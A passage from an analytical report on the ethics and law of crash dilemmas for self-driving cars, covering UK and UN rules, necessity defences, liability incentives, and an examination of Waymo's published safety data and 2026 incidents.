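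The UK government published draft safety principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Under Principle 6 of the draft, each car would try to minimise the risk to its occupants and to other road users, without "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, it would take particular care around those most at risk in a collision, such as pedestrians, cyclists, children and disabled people.

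A passenger-first car could satisfy the wording of Principle 6. Suppose self-driving cars cut deaths among car occupants by 90 per cent but deaths among pedestrians by only 50 per cent, partly because they favour their passengers. Pedestrians would gain much less than they could have, but no group's risk would rise. Even if pedestrian deaths rose by 5 per cent, ministers would have to decide whether the rise was disproportionate. The UK government is stricter in the text accompanying the draft, where it says that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group. If ministers want the principle to require this, they could delete the word "disproportionate".

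The draft doesn't forbid minimising deaths, but it would make swerving onto an occupied pavement hard to defend. Cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code and behave predictably, which suits a rule-utilitarian car better than one that calculates afresh in each emergency. The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided that the early fleets would be too small to produce reliable figures. Inspectors will instead look at how a car behaves. They may notice a car that passes dangerously close to cyclists but miss one that passes each cyclist a few centimetres closer than necessary.

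The UK chose its standard partly to match international rules. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. The text comes in two versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Under Regulation No. 185, countries recognise one another's approvals. The formal notice of the regulation (United Nations, 2026) started a six-month period in which they can object, and the UK government expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027.

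The regulation's general standard is that a car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This limits the total danger a car may cause, but not how that danger is divided between passengers and other road users. Two cars with the same number of expected deaths could both meet the standard, even if most of the deaths were among passengers for one car and among pedestrians for the other. The text may still change. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, the EU, the UK, China, the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia asked the forum in November 2026 to authorise work on amendments, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

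### The United States

When Kirchmair reviewed American law in 2023, neither the federal government nor any state had a rule on how a self-driving car should choose between people. Arizona's 2021 law is typical of the state rules that did exist. It requires a car without a human driver to obey traffic and vehicle-safety laws. If the driving system fails, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", in which a crash is less likely. Pulling over and stopping would usually qualify.

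That requirement covers a car that can't continue its journey, so it gives no guidance to a working car with three pedestrians in front of it. Such a law prohibits none of the three rules, provided the car obeys the traffic code, so the main legal pressure on American makers comes from the courts after a crash. Kirchmair doubts that makers will address the question voluntarily, because any answer they published would involve somebody's death and would be unlikely to help sell cars.

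### Necessity and choices made in advance

Lawyers discussed drivers who must choose a victim long before philosophers took up the trolley problem. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop and has people ahead, to the left and to the right. He asked whether a court could punish the driver for steering into one person when going straight would have killed another, and answered "certainly not". In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a crowded passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable.

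Kirchmair stresses that both men were asking whether to punish someone afterwards, not what a car should do. German criminal law separates a justification, which makes an act lawful, from an excuse, which spares a person who acted unlawfully from punishment. The Ethics Commission says that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but may not be culpable. A court decides culpability by looking back at the driver's particular situation. A programmer who wrote the car's instructions months earlier was not in that situation, and has told thousands of cars to do something that would be unlawful each time.

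A necessity defence may depend on whom the car kills. *碰撞困境中自动驾驶的刑事正当化理论剖析* (Cai, 2022), an article on criminal-law defences for self-driving cars in unavoidable collisions, distinguishes two kinds of necessity. Necessity is no defence if the car kills an innocent road user to escape a danger, but it may be one if the car kills the person who caused the danger, because that person has a duty to bear the risk. Cai also rejects the excuse that nobody could expect a car to endanger its own passengers. Cai argues that people who use a self-driving car can be expected to accept some of the danger it brings, though the car should keep that danger as small as possible.

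In Japan, IATSS's *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles* reach a similar result in a case very close to the three-option example. Somebody suddenly dashes in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake but still hit them, swerve into a guardrail, pole or wall and endanger its passenger, or swerve onto the pavement towards a pedestrian standing there. Because the person who dashed out took the risk, the guidelines give priority to the passenger and the pedestrian. Under the guidelines, the driving system's creators should not face criminal responsibility if the car goes straight on and kills the person in the road.

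On this reasoning, the car in the three-option example may brake if the pedestrians stepped out carelessly, even though braking has the highest expected number of deaths. The reasoning is weaker if the pedestrians are small children, or if a misleading sign sent them into the road. Under Cai's principle, the passengers would then bear more of the danger, and choosing the wall might be better. The car's cameras can't reliably distinguish these cases, so a maker has to choose one response for all of them and defend it afterwards.

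### What a maker faces after hitting a bystander

Suppose a maker programs a car to protect its passenger by steering at a bystander, and the car does so. In the EU, the maker would have broken the type-approval rules. In Germany, prosecutors could ask who chose how much weight to give passengers, and the defence of necessity would probably not protect that person. The bystander's family could also claim compensation and argue that the software's design was defective.

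The Ethics Commission offers makers some reassurance by comparing crash software to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it took all reasonable steps to minimise such risks. The comparison works for a car that swerves because its sensors have failed, but not for one programmed to steer into a bystander to protect its passengers, because that car is working as its maker intended.

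The commission also wants makers to keep monitoring and improving cars they have already sold. A maker that ignored its records of false alarms could hardly claim to have done everything reasonable.

Passengers may sue too. *Innovation and Balance of Legal Regulation and Ethical Governance in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a paper on Chinese law, concludes that an operator that fails to save its passengers has not been negligent if the car truly can't save both them and pedestrians, even though it owes passengers a duty of care that it doesn't owe to pedestrians. By contrast, the paper holds that a car that deliberately hits one person to save another is harming a human being. A maker worried about prosecution would therefore avoid swerving at people, whichever side had more lives at stake.

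Compensation can push the other way. Suppose the maker has to pay $5 million for each death its car causes. Courts in many countries reduce the damages when victims were careless, so the table also shows the maker's expected cost in the three-option example if courts cut the pedestrians' damages by 80 per cent (an invented figure):

| Option | Everyone gets full damages | Pedestrians' damages cut by 80% |
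|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | $3.01 million | $0.61 million |
| B. Steer into the wall | $1.15 million | $1.03 million |
| C. Steer onto the pavement | $0.95 million | $0.83 million |

If courts award full damages, the cheapest option for the maker is the one with the fewest expected deaths. If they cut the pedestrians' damages by more than about 72 per cent, braking becomes the cheapest option, even though it has the most expected deaths. Braking would look even cheaper if the maker had to pay only for defects, since few courts would call a car defective for braking in its own lane.

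China's draft traffic law would add to the pressure against driving onto the pavement. If a car broke a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation unless it could prove that the driving system was not involved. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that in September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court also told lower courts they may order manufacturers and operators to hand over complete driving records when these are needed to establish the cause of a crash.

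Such records would help a bystander's family only if they showed why the car moved as it did. A log of speed and steering would show that the car left its lane, but not that its planner was set to weigh one passenger's life as much as ten other lives. Under the Chinese ethics guidelines, makers should document their algorithms and models and keep them accessible. The German commission wanted an independent body to review the guidance makers follow when programming their cars. If courts could obtain makers' documentation, a maker would have to expect its passenger weight to be disclosed in court.

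## Comparing the rule with how cars behave on the road

Makers don't publish how much weight their cars give to passengers' safety, so for now the public can judge a car only by how it drives. In the United States, the best data come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Other operators publish little or nothing about how far their cars travel, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

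### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first two rows follow from its published differences and percentages:

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Change |
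|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist crash with injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Vehicles colliding at a junction, with injury | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another, with injury | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Luck can easily affect a count as small as three, so Waymo's long-run average over this distance could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes. Even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the human figure.

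In 2025 the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published Waymo's peer-reviewed study of its first 56.7 million miles. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports a 79 per cent reduction in injury crashes, so the result has held up as the fleet has grown.

### How the benchmark works

Waymo bases its figures for human drivers on police records from the counties where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. About 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure to account for them. Without that correction, its reported reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries.

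The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and old cars as well as new ones. A sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re that also compared its cars with recent models driven by humans. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

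The figures cover five areas that get hardly any snow, and leave out many others where Waymo now carries passengers. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven far enough for a reliable comparison. It also needs the police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get one.

### A count by insurers' researchers

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked Waymo's claims in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS, which American insurers fund. They read companies' descriptions of 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed those that happened off public roads or under manual control, or that weren't real crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported about 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to the police, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

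Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. Collision Repair Mag reports that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that crashes with injuries were 81 per cent less frequent, close to Waymo's own figure.

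The check is only partly independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and the descriptions of its crashes. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is also subjective, but Teoh and colleagues made that judgement themselves and still found a large reduction.

### Why crash totals don't reveal the rule

Nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo avoided were collisions between vehicles at junctions. A car can avoid most of these by stopping at red lights and noticing when another driver doesn't. All three rules support doing this, because such a crash endangers both the car's passengers and the people in the other vehicle.

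Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo fell by 95 per cent, but those that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by only 82 per cent. This gap is more likely to come from other drivers running into the back of Waymo cars than from the cars favouring their own passengers. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, but were themselves rear-ended only 40 per cent less often. In a rear-end crash, the front airbags usually go off in the car behind.

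The larger fall in pedestrian injuries doesn't show that Waymo favours pedestrians either, because a car that notices people sooner will hit fewer of them however much weight it gives to its passengers' safety.

Waymo's main totals also would not show a shift of harm from one person to another, because they record only the worst injury to anyone in each crash. The total would rise by one whether a car hit a pedestrian to spare its passenger or hurt its passenger to spare the pedestrian.

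A passenger weight of 100 has no effect when the car is empty, as it is in many crashes. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that 31 of the 64 driverless crashes involved an empty Waymo.

However, a regulator could get help estimating the weight a car gives its passengers by comparing how much room the same car leaves cyclists when it is empty and when it is occupied. In the earlier example of a car between a lorry and a cyclist, a higher passenger weight leaves the cyclist less room, but an empty car would give the cyclist nearly all the free space whatever the passenger weight. The more the gap shrinks when somebody gets in, the higher the weight. If the gap stays the same, the planner probably isn't taking the people inside into account. Outsiders can't make this comparison with Waymo's public data, which covers mileage and crashes.

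### What Waymo says it aims for

Waymo (2022) says that it tests how well its software "avoids crashes and mitigates serious injury risk in urgent situations". Unlike Mercedes' manager, who named the people he would save, it does not say whether a passenger's injury counts for more than a pedestrian's. Waymo's stated aim suits an act-utilitarian car, but a maker could also pursue it with a passenger weight of 3.

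Waymo judges the results against NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), a model of a human driver who is sober and never looks away from the danger. This is a stricter standard than the average driver, because no real driver is always so attentive.

In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a fuller model called ReD, for Reference Driver, developed with Delft University of Technology. While NIEON mainly estimates when a driver would react, ReD also estimates whether she would brake, swerve or do both, and how she might avoid danger in the first place.

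The research behind it appears in Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Their simulated driver constantly predicts what the other vehicle will do, and at first expects it to obey the rules of the road. If events surprise her enough, she abandons her plan and picks the best of a limited number of new ones. A plan scores well if it:

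- keeps her at the speed she wants;
- keeps her in her lane;
- avoids harsh braking and steering;
- prevents a collision or makes it slower;
- leaves a safety margin;
- helps her find out what is happening.

Schumann and colleagues tested the model on three emergencies: a car ahead brakes, an oncoming vehicle crosses into the driver's lane, and another vehicle fails to give way at a junction. None involved a pedestrian or a cyclist. The model measures the severity of a collision by the speed at which the two parties meet, regardless of who they are. On that measure, hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h counts as less severe than hitting a car at 40 km/h, although the pedestrian is far more likely to be seriously hurt than the car's occupants.

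This may not matter for a model meant to predict what human drivers do. But outperforming that model shows only that a car avoids collisions well, which a passenger-first car and an impartial one could both do.

### A child near a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl just after dropping off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, describes the collision in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo, which was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her with the right side of its front. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

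According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, while a fully attentive driver in Waymo's model would have hit her at about 14 mph.

All three rules would probably have required the car to brake in its lane. The car had no passengers, and steering left would have taken it into the queue, while steering right would have taken it towards the kerb she was running to. The crash is therefore no evidence of how much weight Waymo gives to passengers.

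The choice of speed beforehand was less clear-cut. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so the braking that slowed this car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped it from 15.9 mph (17² − 6² = 253, and √253 = 15.9). A 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point of impact. If the car had kept to 15 mph a little longer, it would probably have stopped in time, assuming the girl had appeared at the same distance.

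Driving 200 metres at 15 mph instead of 17 takes about 3.5 seconds longer. On the earlier scale for comparing lost time with lost life, delaying one passenger that long is as bad as a 1 in 360 million risk of death. An act-utilitarian car would slow down if doing so cut the risk of killing a child by more than that, which seems likely outside a school at drop-off time. A strict passenger-first car would have little reason to slow down, because hitting a child at 17 mph hardly endangers anyone inside.

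NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an investigation into the same question, whether the car was cautious enough given the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo compared the car with a hypothetical attentive driver, but it appears to have assumed that this driver was also going 17 mph when the girl ran out. If so, the comparison doesn't show whether the car was cautious enough.

### Two crashes that other vehicles began

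According to a crash report from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (2024), a Waymo was waiting at the lights in Los Angeles on 20 December 2024 when an SUV in an oncoming lane ran a red light and hit a car crossing the junction. The SUV then swerved, narrowly missing a pedestrian, and hit the Waymo and a pickup truck that was also waiting.

Suppose the SUV had been a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h. By the injury figures given earlier, the pedestrian would have had about a 10 per cent chance of dying if hit. Hitting a stationary vehicle of the same weight would have changed each vehicle's speed by only about 25 km/h, which kills fewer than 3 per cent of belted drivers. An act-utilitarian car would therefore have swerved into the waiting vehicles. A strict passenger-first car would have hit the pedestrian, because that is safer for the people inside. A car following the empty-space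 rule would also have hit the pedestrian, because there were vehicles in the space beside it, but it would have avoided the situation altogether by stopping at the red light.

The second crash, on 26 July 2026, resembles Goodall's bus on the bridge. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a car in Los Angeles that seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow line and hit the front of a Waymo. Both of the Waymo's riders reported injuries. If there was room on the right, the Waymo would have moved over under all three rules. If there were people on the pavement, a passenger-first car might have driven at them to avoid the crash, while a car following the empty-space rule would have braked and been hit.

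Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone, so it would count this crash as serious even though the other car hit the pedestrian before reaching the Waymo. Even the three serious crashes in Waymo's record may therefore overstate the harm its cars caused.

### Construction zones and school buses

Waymo's most public failures of 2026 did not involve a dilemma. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis because some had driven past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November three more drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, California, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break.

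California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November after finding that its cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The ban stays until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides in every other market, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, so they don't include these incidents or show how safe the cars are on freeways.

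The cars have also driven past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to correct this. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the corrected software, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, but Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions.

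None of the three rules would send a car into a group of road workers or past a bus while children are getting off. The cars may have failed to detect the cones and flashing lights, or they may have detected them and responded wrongly. Changing the weight given to passengers would not fix either fault.

### How often a car faces a real dilemma

Once an emergency has begun, a good rule can matter more than good perception. In the example of 1,000 alarms, cutting the share of misread alarms from 20 to 10 per cent saves 21 lives if the cars choose between the pavement and braking. Letting the cars make that choice instead of always braking saves 41 lives, even if they still misread 20 per cent of alarms. The rule matters less overall because such emergencies are rare.

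Waymo doesn't count dilemmas, but its crash record gives a rough idea of how many its cars could have faced. If all three serious crashes were dilemmas, which is unlikely, and one dilemma in five leads to a serious injury, Waymo's cars would have faced about 15 dilemmas, or one every 18 million miles. Waymo equates its total mileage with more than 300 human lifetimes of driving, so that would be about one dilemma every 20 lifetimes.

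The rule in the earlier example saves lives in emergencies but adds a little risk at ordinary junctions, so it is worthwhile only if cars meet more than one emergency every 400,000 junctions. Assuming Waymo's cars crossed five junctions per mile, they met at most about one dilemma every 90 million junctions. At that rate, the rule would kill more than 200 times as many people as it saved. A maker should therefore reject an emergency rule that makes ordinary driving even slightly worse.

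Even rare dilemmas would be numerous across a country. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at one dilemma every 18 million miles they would face about 180,000 a year. If the true rate were a hundredth of that, they would still face about 1,800.
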